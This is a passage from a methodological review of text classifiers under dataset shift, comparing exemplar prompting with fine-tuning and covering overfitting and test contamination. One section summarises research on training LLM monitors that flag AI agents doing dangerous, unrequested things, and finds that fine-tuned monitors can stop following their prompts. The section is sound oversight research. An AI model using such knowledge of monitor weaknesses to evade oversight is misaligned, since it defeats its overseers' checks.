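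Girón and colleagues' results show that a method can keep more of its source performance on other datasets and still perform worse on them. In their method, a language model answers a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions about a post, and a small decision tree uses the answers to classify the post as hate speech or not. They measure robustness by relative AUC, which is the ROC-AUC on the target dataset as a percentage of the ROC-AUC on the source. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama and one source dataset, relative AUC averaged 108.5% for the checklist and 98.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the average ROC-AUC on the other datasets was 0.684 for the checklist and 0.851 for the fine-tuned model.

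A failed training run had the highest average relative AUC in the study, 193.6%. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.149 on its source dataset and averaged 0.288 on the others, both far worse than guessing. A drop or a ratio should therefore always appear next to the scores it came from.

### How certain the average is

A confidence interval usually shows how much a score might change with other texts from the same datasets. A project about to classify a new kind of text needs to know how much it might change with other datasets. Resampling can estimate both kinds of variation:

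1. Draw K datasets at random from the K in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Within each dataset drawn, draw as many texts as it has, again allowing repeats.
3. Compute the average score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

Skipping the first step can make a result look far too certain. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the ROC-AUC, which reflects only the number of texts. Accuracy has the same problem. It averages 80.6% when each of the 17 datasets counts equally, and varying only the texts gives an interval of about ±0.5 points. But accuracy has a standard deviation of 16.4 points across datasets, so treating the datasets as a sample gives roughly ±8.4 points, or 72% to 89%.

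With few datasets, even resampling them gives too narrow an interval. In the invented table, the average transfer scores are 76% on A, 72% on B and 68% on C. If we draw three datasets with replacement, all three are C in 1 of 27 draws, or 3.7%, and all three are A equally often. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so if only the datasets vary, the interval runs from 68% to 76%. Resampling cannot produce a dataset harder than C or easier than A, although a new dataset could well be either.

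A better guide for small numbers is the ordinary interval for a mean:

mean ± t × s / √K

Here s is the standard deviation of the K dataset scores, and t is a multiplier that grows as K shrinks. With three datasets, s = 4 and t = 4.30, so the interval is 72 ± 9.9, or about 62% to 82%. With ten datasets and the same s, t falls to 2.26 and the interval narrows to ±2.9. If each of the three datasets had 1,000 test texts, an interval that accounted only for the choice of texts would be about ±1.6. Labelling more texts would not narrow the ±9.9.

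Even this interval is approximate. The scores are not fully independent, because each dataset also serves as a source for the others. The formula also assumes that the datasets are a random sample of those the user might encounter, but researchers usually use whatever datasets are public.

To compare two methods, it is better to subtract their scores on each dataset and then compute the interval for the differences. A hard dataset usually lowers both scores, so the differences tend to vary less than the scores themselves. If one method leads by 3, 4 and 5 points on three datasets, the average lead is 4 ± 2.5 points, even if the scores themselves vary widely across datasets.

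## What experiments across datasets have found

The most direct test would be to prompt a model with exemplars retrieved from one dataset, fine-tune the same model on that dataset, and score both on another. Researchers have mostly run only parts of this comparison. Some retrieve exemplars from a dataset other than the test dataset but don't train a model for comparison, while others train a comparison model on another dataset but give the prompted model no retrieved exemplars. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing where each method's labels came from.

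### A category missing from the exemplars

The mildest shift keeps the same platforms and annotators but removes one category from the exemplars. Wu and colleagues tested this for each of their 12 categories of illicit promotion. They prompted Mistral-7B with 64 random exemplars, half benign and half illicit, and had it label texts from one category as illicit or benign. The illicit exemplars either included a few from that category or came only from the other 11. The table gives the percentage of each category's texts that the model correctly flagged.

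| Category | No exemplars | Category included | Category left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Others | 88.6 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Drugs | 91.0 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Counterfeits | 68.3 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Data theft | 69.2 | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| Pornography | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| Fraud | 51.2 | 93.8 | 87.8 |
| Gambling | 59.9 | 80.4 | 67.1 |
| Weapons | 66.0 | 93.9 | 79.3 |
| Money laundering | 84.9 | 91.2 | 76.0 |
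| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 98.8 | 76.4 |
| Advertising | 72.6 | 91.8 | 62.7 |
| Average | 75.1 | 91.9 | 82.6 |

Leaving a category out of the exemplars lowered the score by less than 6 points for seven of the 12 categories, the result the paper emphasises, and by 13 to 29 points for the other five. On average, exemplars from the other categories produced a little under half the gain of the full set. For pornography, money laundering and advertising, they gave worse results than no exemplars. "Advertising" here means activities such as manipulating search rankings, which have little in common with selling drugs or stolen data.

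Each test set held only illicit texts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model flagging more texts of every kind. With exemplars, it recognised 84.3% of benign texts, down from 87.9% without them. The exemplars were also drawn at random, so the results don't show how well a retriever would do. It might find the most useful neighbouring categories, or it might fill the prompt with harmless texts that share the new category's vocabulary.

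### Two platforms in one pool

The same paper's accuracy of 92.6% comes from a balanced test set with equal numbers of texts from search engines and Twitter. Its summary instead links that figure to a separate set of 200,000 texts from those platforms. Those texts had no labels, so Wu and colleagues checked 1,000 random predictions per platform by hand. F1 was 0.84 on search results but about 0.79 on Twitter, because many of the flagged tweets were benign.

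One experiment compared Mistral-7B, prompted with 32 retrieved exemplars, with two existing detectors on the balanced set. A random forest (a vote over many decision trees) built for search results scored 73.3%, and a transformer fine-tuned for Twitter scored 83.4%. Half of the test texts came from a platform that each detector was not built for, whereas Mistral-7B's exemplar pool held equal numbers of texts from both platforms.

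The result shows that one pool of examples can serve two platforms without separate prompts, but not that examples from one platform work on another. A fair comparison would be with a model that was also trained on both platforms. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the mixed pool, it scored 95.2% on their original test set, which was also balanced between the platforms.

Of the texts that only the prompted model flagged, people judged 61.8% to be illicit or borderline, compared with 45.7% of those that only the Twitter detector flagged. Each method found promotion that the other missed, but also raised many false alarms.

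### Exemplars from another dataset

Jiang and colleagues took exemplars from one dataset and tested on another. On two sets of reviews and Subj, their selector, TopK+L2D, beat ConE by an average of 4.4 points. It beat a third method, which ranks candidates by how compactly they let the model encode the answer, by 3.2 points. When the exemplars came from the same dataset as the test texts, its average leads on these three datasets were only 2.0 and 1.2 points. Careful selection may therefore matter more when the exemplars come from a different dataset.

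The averages compare one selector with another, so they don't show whether the borrowed examples work better than a prompt with no examples. They also include the mismatched pairs involving Subj.

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (April 2026) does include the empty prompt, though it tests reasoning instead of text classification. Liu, Li and colleagues retrieved worked examples from one benchmark of mathematics or logic problems and gave them to a model solving problems from another. They tested 25 pairs of source and target, drawn from six benchmarks. The next table shows accuracy, in percent, on a set of logic puzzles when the examples were deductive proofs from the ProofWriter benchmark.

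| Model | No exemplars | BM25 | Nearest by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 60.7 | 41.3 | 61.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.0 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 77.7 | 87.0 | 90.0 |

Examples chosen from other datasets by shared words lowered the smallest model's score by 19 points and raised the largest model's by 9. In the study's worst case, Gemma3-4B fell from 93.0% to 65.4% on a set of deduction problems when BM25, which matches texts by shared words, supplied it with logic puzzles. With embedding retrieval, it fell only to 90.6%.

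Liu and colleagues count losses for the 27-billion-parameter model in just five of the 25 pairs. They propose that models above a certain size can use foreign examples, while the surface differences distract smaller models. Adding more examples did not consistently help models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Examples from other datasets may help classification less than they help reasoning tasks. A large model can apply the method in a worked proof to a different puzzle, but a labelled text shows where one group of annotators drew a boundary, and another group may have drawn it elsewhere. The losses in small models are more relevant here than the gains in large ones, since many of the classification experiments use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

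### Prompting against training on another dataset

When the training and test texts come from one dataset, fine-tuning usually wins. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, found this on most of ten datasets in five languages. In classifying news as left, right or centre, Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of about 0.42 when prompted without examples and 0.79 after fine-tuning. On one set of hyperpartisan articles, though, one model scored 0.81 with a full codebook in its prompt and 0.82 after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that has learned a dataset's conventions has an advantage in these tests, but it may lose that advantage on another dataset.

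Researchers have tested this most often on hate speech. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, November 2026) used three datasets of English posts: Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. The researchers trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on the other two. They compared it with Llama-3-8B, prompted with two fixed examples from outside all three datasets, and scored both models by ROC-AUC.

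| BERT trained on | Tested on | BERT | Llama-3-8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| HateXplain | HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 |
| HatEval | Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain | Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 |
| Davidson | HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 |
| HatEval | HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 |
| Average | | 0.672 | 0.874 |

Llama scores 20 points higher than BERT on average. Thousands of labels from a different dataset helped BERT far less than general knowledge helped Llama. Scores on Davidson are very high partly because the researchers made the task easier by dropping many of the merely offensive tweets, which are the hardest to separate from hate.

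BERT averaged 0.765 with 200 labelled texts from the target dataset, 0.852 with 1,000, and 0.891 with 2,000, at which point it scored higher than Llama.

Shubeli and colleagues combined the two models by having Llama label the target dataset's texts, then training BERT on the labels Llama assigned with high confidence. BERT averaged 0.861 without any human labels from the target. With 200 to 800 human labels added, depending on the pair of datasets, it outperformed every method that used none.

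Such adaptation can be fragile even within one dataset. In HatEval, tweets with certain hashtags and terms have different rates of hate in the official training and test sets, so the main experiments used only texts from the training set. On those texts, BERT scored 0.871 and 0.865 after adaptation with 2,000 human labels. On the official test set, the same method scored 0.657 and 0.683, while Llama's score fell only from 0.799 to 0.763. BERT had apparently learned associations between hashtags and hate that held in the training set but not in the test set.

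### The same model, prompted and trained

BERT has 110 million parameters and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion, so the comparison above is between a small model and a large one as well as between training and prompting. Girón and colleagues compared training with prompting at matched model sizes. They prompted eight models without exemplars and fine-tuned models of the same families and sizes on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. The table gives average ROC-AUC on four other datasets.

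| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 0.742 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.673 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.743 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.762 | 0.886 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.740 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.791 | 0.896 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.788 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.778 | 0.889 |

Five of the eight prompted models beat the fine-tuned BERT by 2 points or more. But every model did 10 to 18 points better after training on another dataset than when prompted. A researcher who compared only BERT with a prompted 12-billion-parameter model would wrongly conclude that prompting the larger model works better on new datasets than training it.

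Measuring Hate Speech is large and covers many kinds of target and severity, which probably makes it good training data. The researchers also trained models on two narrower sources, HateXplain and posts from a white supremacist forum, and fine-tuning still beat prompting in 15 of these 16 cases. In the exception, Mistral 24B averaged 0.658 after training on HateXplain and 0.803 when prompted. On one of the four test sets, the trained version scored 0.524, close to guessing. Nobody could have predicted these low scores from its 0.924 on HateXplain itself.

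The prompts simply asked whether a text was hate speech, with no definition or exemplars. The study's checklist method raised most of the scores, but it isn't purely prompting, because its decision tree learns from the source dataset's labels. Retrieved exemplars from Measuring Hate Speech might also have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't try them.

### Training on many datasets at once

Several foreign datasets might help more than one. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (August 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 English datasets of hateful and toxic text, totaling about 650,000 examples. They wrote each task as an instruction with an answer. They then trained nine more versions, each without one of the datasets used for testing.

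Fifteen of the test tasks involve classification. On these, the model averaged 52.4 out of 100 (mostly macro F1) when prompted without examples. It averaged 58.0 after training on all the datasets except the one being tested, and 71.0 when that dataset was included. The other 35 datasets therefore supplied less than a third of the improvement from full training, and the rest depended on training with labels from the tested dataset.

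Training on other datasets lowered the score on five of the 15 tasks. Three of these tasks are at least partly about whether an offensive post has a target. In HatEval's training data, 51% of offensive posts have a target, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. A model trained on two of these datasets would learn the wrong proportion for the third. The largest drop was from 63.4 to 44.0.

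On HatEval's basic question of whether a tweet is hateful, the model scored 56.8 even after training on HatEval itself, slightly below its untrained score of 58.1. This agrees with what Shubeli and colleagues found on the official test set.

GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, averaged 58.6 on the same 15 tasks when prompted without exemplars, about the same as the small model trained on everything but the target. Edman and colleagues also tried adding exemplars to the small model's prompt, but no version they tried did as well as the instructions alone.

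Training helped in English, but the fully trained model did worse than the untrained one when classifying posts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset stayed competitive. This smaller amount of training seems to have taught the model the task without making it dependent on English.

### A trained model that ignores its prompt

Training a model on one classification question can also improve its answers to a different one. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack. They then gave the models records of AI agents at work and asked whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. Training on the cyberattack question produced 75% as much improvement as training directly on such records.

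Examples from other datasets still helped when the target dataset had a few labeled examples of its own. Martin and Roger kept adding cyberattack conversations to a small set of agent records, and accuracy on the agent records was still rising when the conversations outnumbered them 14 to 1. The source closest in subject to the target helped most.

The same training could stop a model from following its prompt. One model trained to flag only cyberattacks began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation too, although its prompt still asked only about cyberattacks. In another case, the researchers kept the harmful conversations but changed the question to whether the user was French. The model had answered this question correctly before training, but afterward it still answered "yes" to the harmful conversations.

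In both cases, the model had learned its rule from the training examples and no longer used the instructions. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning made models keep a category's original label after its definition had moved. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

A fine-tuned model can fail to follow new prompts on texts like its training data, which matters for a project that expects its categories to change. The project can test for this by asking the model about something unrelated to its training task, using familiar texts. Tests on other texts may miss the problem because the model may follow new prompts well there. Retrieved examples can also pull a model away from its instructions, but the project can replace them in minutes.

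### Size, prior knowledge or exemplars

A prompted model can beat a trained one on an unfamiliar dataset for reasons other than its prompt. It is often far larger and may have learned more about the subject in pretraining. Its pretraining data may even have included the test texts. The better score therefore doesn't show how much the exemplars helped, or whether they helped at all.

Girón and colleagues and Edman and colleagues both compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, which removes the difference in model size. Fine-tuning on other datasets usually worked better than prompting. Much of BERT's trouble with new datasets therefore seems to come from BERT itself rather than from fine-tuning in general.

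BERT differs from newer models in more than its number of parameters. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, fine-tuned several models on tweets that express hatred indirectly, through sarcasm or coded terms. They tested the models on that dataset and three others. The table shows macro F1 out of 100.

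| Model | Parameters | Same dataset | Average on three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, best earlier method | under 1 billion | 80.6 | 59.3 |
| Stella | 1.5 billion | 79.7 | 72.0 |
| Jasper | 2 billion | 81.7 | 72.8 |
| NV-Embed | 7 billion | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 77.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 77.0 | 64.0 |

All seven models score within 5 points of one another on the dataset they trained on, but their scores spread over 19 points on the others. Stella, Jasper and NV-Embed are embedding models, already trained to compare texts, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 are ordinary language models. Among the embedding models, the larger ones transferred better. But Llama 3 scored 13 points lower than Stella, despite having five times as many parameters.

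The earlier training in comparing texts is the most likely explanation, although the researchers also used different training settings for the two groups. Cheremetiev and colleagues didn't prompt any of the models to classify, so the results can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning is better under shift. But they show that a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa baseline can understate what training achieves by almost 20 points.

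To examine the role of prior knowledge, Shubeli and colleagues repeated their experiment with two models whose training data are public. OLMo-7B averaged 0.873 with the same prompts and the same two exemplars as Llama. OLMo-1B averaged 0.654, slightly below BERT, despite being about nine times BERT's size. The prompt and exemplars evidently worked only with a model that could already recognise hate speech. The two OLMo models also differ in their later training, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of size.

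Because OLMo's pretraining data are public, the researchers could also check them for contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's pretraining data. Nobody outside Meta can run the same check on Llama. The researchers found between a third and three fifths of the test texts in OLMo's data. The model may not have memorised these texts or their labels, but their presence makes the scores harder to interpret. The researchers therefore ran another test on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, after removing every text that matched the pretraining data. OLMo-7B still scored 0.870, so memorised test texts can't explain its ability there.

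Measuring the effect of exemplars requires running the same model with and without them. Wu's and Liu's teams did this, and both found that foreign exemplars sometimes help and sometimes hurt. Shubeli's team always included the two exemplars, so we don't know how much they contributed to Llama's 20-point lead over BERT. They probably contributed little, since Girón's prompted models also did well against BERT without exemplars.

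A single experiment could settle the question by testing one model on the target dataset under four conditions: with no exemplars, with exemplars from the source dataset, with exemplars from the target, and after fine-tuning on the source. The model's size and prior knowledge would then be the same for all four scores.

### When even perfect exemplars fail

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) used simple functions instead of language to test whether in-context learning still works under distribution shift. They trained small transformers from scratch. Each prompt gives several points on a curve, such as a straight line, and the model must predict the height of another point. The given points determine the curve completely, so a perfect answer is always possible.

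During training, the slope and intercept of each line lay between −1 and 1. On new lines from that range, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.000009. The error rose to 0.62 when both numbers were drawn from between −3 and 3, and to 27 when they were drawn from between −10 and 10, where always answering zero would give an error of about 44. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, stayed exact throughout. The transformer had learned to approximate line-fitting on lines like those in its training, but its method failed on steeper ones.

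Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two parts of the architecture. A final step rescales the numbers used to compute the model's answer, which limits how large the answer can be. Under the shift, attention can also concentrate on only a few of the given points. Training a model without the final rescaling removed the limit, but the errors still grew sharply.

The first problem hardly applies to classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels. The second could apply, since a classifier also has to weigh its exemplars against one another. A large language model has seen far more varied material than these small networks, so it probably generalises much further, but its limits are unknown. It could misuse relevant, correctly labelled exemplars on a specialised kind of text that its pretraining barely covered, and only testing it on labelled texts of that kind would reveal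 this.

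## Whether leaving the weights unchanged prevents overfitting

A fine-tuned model that does well on its own dataset and badly on others may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental features of its training texts as well as the task. Prompting with exemplars leaves the weights unchanged, and Wu and colleagues write that it avoids overfitting "by design".

Fine-tuning goes through the labelled texts several times and adjusts the weights at each step. Early adjustments mostly capture patterns that also hold for new texts, but later ones increasingly fit details specific to the training texts, so someone has to decide when to stop. A prompted model reads its exemplars once for each query text and keeps nothing from them afterwards, so it can't overfit from being trained on them for too long.

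Wu and colleagues support this with fine-tuning results. They trained Mistral-7B with low-rank adaptation on 4,480 texts and tested it after each pass through the data.

| Passes | F1 | Illicit texts found | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.952 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.918 | 99.2% | 15.6% |

The third pass made the results clearly worse. On a test set with 560 benign texts, it added about 41 false alarms and found only about two more illicit texts.

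Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the drop in F1, but the evidence is incomplete. Clear overfitting would raise the score on the training texts while lowering the score on new texts, but the paper gives no training scores. With 2,240 texts, F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.922 and then rose to 0.926, but with 1,120 or fewer it rose after every pass. A learning rate that was too high, or one unlucky run, could also have caused the drop. Even so, fine-tuning can go on for too long, and prompting removes that risk.

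### A perfect fit without training

Overfitting means fitting a particular sample of texts in a way that reduces accuracy on new ones. A procedure can do this without adjusting any weights, and the simplest example is a nearest-neighbour vote with one neighbour. If we test it on its own pool, each text's nearest neighbour is the text itself, so the vote is always right (unless the pool holds identical texts with different labels). It makes mistakes on new texts, as Narnoli and Surdeanu found on six datasets. The table gives accuracy on new texts, in percent.

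| Dataset | Vote, one neighbour | Vote, ten neighbours | GPT-4o-mini, one exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85 | 88 | 83 |
| News Category | 80 | 82 | 86 |
| Implicit Prompts | 69 | 78 | 74 |
| SST-2 | 68 | 72 | 92 |
| AuTexTification | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| SemEval-2019 | 39 | 46 | 58 |

On SemEval-2019, the one-neighbour vote is 100% accurate on its own pool but only 39% accurate on new texts. A ten-neighbour vote fits its pool less closely, because the other nine labels can outvote a text's own, but it scores 2 to 9 points higher on new texts in every dataset. Using one neighbour instead of ten therefore improves the fit to the pool and lowers accuracy on new texts, as too much training does.

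Unlike a one-neighbour vote, a language model can draw on its pretraining, which is how GPT-4o-mini scored 92% on SST-2 when given the same single exemplar. But a language model can also reproduce its exemplars' labels almost perfectly. Three of four models did so when Wu and colleagues hid a labelled copy of the query text in the prompt, which amounts to testing a model on its own training set. Mistral-7B scored 94.4% on test texts that it had to classify from 200 similar exemplars.

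*Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (2024) proves that a model can memorise the examples in its prompt, including wrong ones, and still answer new questions well, which researchers call benign overfitting. For example, if a prompt lists countries with their capitals and some of the capitals are wrong, a model may repeat those errors and still give the right capitals for countries that were not on the list.

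The paper analyses a simplified transformer, which memorises its exemplars and does badly on new inputs when the classes are close together. The proof does not cover large language models, but if the same holds for them, schemes with many overlapping labels are the most at risk of overfitting.

### Choosing the prompt on the test texts

Picking the best of several prompts by their test scores fits the choice to the test set. Suppose someone tries several prompts that are all equally good, with true accuracy a, on n texts. The best score will exceed a by about

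c × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where c is 0.85 for three prompts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten prompts and a true accuracy of 80%, the best score is about 2 points too high on 1,000 texts and 12 points too high on 25. The formula assumes that the prompts make independent errors. Real prompts share many errors, which makes the excess smaller.

The illicit-promotion study may have this problem. Wu and colleagues tried different models, retrievers, label names and numbers of exemplars before comparing their best configuration with fine-tuning, although they write that prompting needs no hyperparameter tuning (searching for good settings). They describe a training set and a test set but no development set, so they apparently used test scores to choose the configuration. They apparently also used test scores when they chose to report the fine-tuned model after two training passes instead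 of three. With 1,120 test texts, the effect on either method's score is probably small.

In the first years of few-shot prompting, researchers who reported good results from a handful of examples had often chosen their prompts with large labelled sets, according to *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). In the paper's experiments, prompts chosen using only the handful of examples were barely better than random ones and much worse than prompts chosen with the extra labels.

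The risk has grown now that language models write and revise prompts automatically. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), GPT-5 rewrote the prompts of two smaller models after seeing which questions they got wrong. In the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples, which guided the rewriting, and by 5.2 points on test examples that GPT-5 never saw, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over.

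One of the tasks is to classify whether a statement counts as hearsay under American law. With a new prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 12.0 points on the 25 validation examples but fell by 2.0 points on the 49 test examples. The new prompt corrected eight test answers and spoiled nine, a net loss of one. In ten further runs, test accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points in the five that used more detailed feedback and 5.7 points in the five that didn't. All ten runs started from the same first revision, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent runs.

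Mitra and Mahmud also deliberately tried the forbidden procedure of giving the test examples as feedback. Accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them, even though the model that answered the questions did not change.

An optimiser could overfit by pasting test examples into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud searched the final prompts from their main runs for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts and only stock phrases in the other three. But a prompt can probably also overfit through rules that happen to suit a particular sample.

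A search over fewer options overfits less. For example, if Mishra and colleagues had chosen the number of exemplars on their test sets, their scores would have risen very little. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats every such search, including the selection of exemplars, as fitting a finite sample and warns that overfitting is common when the sample is small.

Tuning a prompt can still improve results on new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned the prompts of an AI research assistant on 24 tasks, then tested them on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 tasks was larger, which the paper attributes to choosing between prompts on a small sample with noisy grading.

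To check for this kind of overfitting, a user can score the original and chosen prompts once on labelled texts that were not used to make any choices. If most of the improvement disappears, that suggests overfitting. Both the development set and the held-out set need to be large enough to show differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for judging whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by ten examples on a held-out set of 120.

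### Copies of test texts in the pool

When the pool of labeled examples contains a copy of a test text, the retriever finds it and the model usually repeats its label, so the test measures how well the system looks up stored answers.

*DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a research competition in which systems had to restate social media posts as clear claims. Many test posts overlapped heavily with posts whose answers the competitors already had, and at least one was a complete match. For such a post, the best a system can do is return the stored answer.

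Mishra and colleagues removed exact copies from the pool before testing (17 texts for Manifesto, 48 for BFRS and none for CCC). Also removing near copies, even with the cosine similarity threshold as low as 0.85, hardly changed their F1.

Other datasets have more overlap between training and test examples. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined six datasets of malicious programs converted to images. Removing near copies lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial overlap, but did not measurably lower it on the other two.

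Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which could itself lower accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers kept the test images fixed and added duplicates of the training images back. Accuracy did not return to its old level, so the lost accuracy had come from test images with a copy in the training set. The experiment used trained image classifiers, but the same comparison would work for a pool of texts.

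A project can measure the overlap by finding each test text's highest similarity to any text in the pool. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which retrieves worked solutions to mathematics problems, reports these similarities after removing everything above 0.90. None of the 500 problems listed for either of its two benchmarks is above that limit, and the paper concludes that no near copies remain.

That conclusion is too strong. The filter leaves no pair with a similarity above 0.90, but the closest remaining pair scores 0.898. The average problem on one benchmark has a neighbour at 0.864, so the limit separates pairs that differ very little in similarity. Only reading the closest remaining pairs can show whether they are copies. The right limit also depends on the encoder, because encoders distribute their scores differently.

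After reading the closest pairs, the user should remove the copies from the pool and score the same test texts again. A large drop in accuracy means the check has failed. If accuracy falls from 99% to 80% on texts that had a copy and stays the same on the rest, the old score depended on looking up those copies.

Some repetition is legitimate, because bank customers ask the same questions every day and a classifier in use will benefit from having those questions among its examples. The test set should then contain about the same proportion of repeats as the incoming messages, and the project should report accuracy on new questions separately.

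### Test texts in the pretraining data

The user leaves the weights unchanged, but the developer has already trained them. If the pretraining data included the test set with its answers, the model may have memorised those answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some continued with other questions from the same test set. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer options and the correct answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none.

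The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. Over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and DeepSeek's from 77.95 to 76.48, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is severe because a model could have answered some leaked questions correctly without memorising them, so the lower scores are not estimates of performance on new questions.

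The study's benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not the common text classification datasets. Many of those datasets have also been public for years, so a prompted model's high score on one of them deserves the same suspicion.

Grushina and colleagues tested models on 24 older tabular datasets. They first checked whether a model recognised a dataset, then asked it to fill in missing cells and compared its success with guessing from the column's common values. Qwen3-14B seemed to recognise 11 of the datasets but could rarely fill in their cells better than chance.

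The paper describes two of the 24 datasets as likely leaked, but its results support that label for only one. On a set of American census records, GPT-4o-mini filled in 53.0% of the cells correctly, compared with 38.5% expected from guessing. On a set of telephone customers, Qwen3-14B beat guessing by 5.6 points, which is only "suspicious" on the paper's scale. The researchers did not test the cells of datasets that no model had recognised, so they could have missed some leaks.

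Grushina and colleagues also tested the models on eight datasets published after October 2024, too late for most of the models to have seen them in training. GPT-4o-mini's average ROC-AUC without exemplars was 0.731 on the older datasets and 0.664 on the new ones. The score of TabPFN-3 Plus, a table model from a family pretrained on artificial data, also fell, by 4.3 points according to the paper's table and 7.7 according to its text. This suggests that memorisation of the older datasets isn't the main reason for the drop, and Grushina and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are probably just harder. With only eight new datasets, a small effect of memorisation remains possible.

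Such a comparison model makes the check much more informative:

excess drop = (old score − new score) for the language model − (old score − new score) for the comparison model

The comparison model must be one that cannot have been trained on the old test set, such as a simple classifier trained on the pool. A clearly positive result suggests contamination, and so does a model that writes out test texts absent from its prompt. Passing either check is weaker evidence that there was no contamination, because a model may have learned from a test set without being able to reproduce it, and new datasets are no longer unseen once developers train on them. Grushina and colleagues could not find enough datasets newer than GLM-4.7 Flash, the most recent model they tested.

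### Absorbing one dataset's habits

Even a clean test set can hide overfitting if it comes from the same source as the retrieval pool. Examples reflect their authors' vocabulary and how their annotators drew the boundaries between classes, and a retriever ranks examples higher when they resemble the query text in these respects too.

Mishra and colleagues' results on party manifestos allow a rough estimate of how much this can matter. The next table gives weighted F1 on the test set. In the last column, the retriever could not use any sentence from the manifesto that the query text came from.

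| Model | No exemplars | Nearest exemplars | Without near copies (0.85 or above) | Without the same manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.524 |

Excluding exemplars from the manifesto being classified reduced the gain from exemplars by 46% for Mistral-7B and 54% for Llama. Part of this reduction may come from losing the most relevant sentences on a subject, rather than from losing cues to a party's style or a coder's habits. Either way, a project with no labelled sentences from the manifestos it plans to classify should expect the lower scores.

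The wording of the instructions can also overfit to the quirks of a dataset. *TextReg* (2026) uses the term "prompt distributional overfitting" for cases where a prompt still works on held-out texts from its own dataset but does worse on related tasks. Such prompts often grow longer during optimisation as they accumulate narrow instructions that suit particular examples. A test set drawn from the same dataset cannot reveal the problem, because it has the same quirks.

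One way to test whether the classifier depends on a text's source is to exclude exemplars from the same source as the query text, such as the same author, platform or document, and score the test texts again. If this lowers the score much more than removing near copies did, the classifier depends on the source. Testing on a different dataset is stricter because it also changes the annotators. The gap between scores in ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out tests reflects the same failure on a larger scale.

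### The kind of overfitting that prompting avoids

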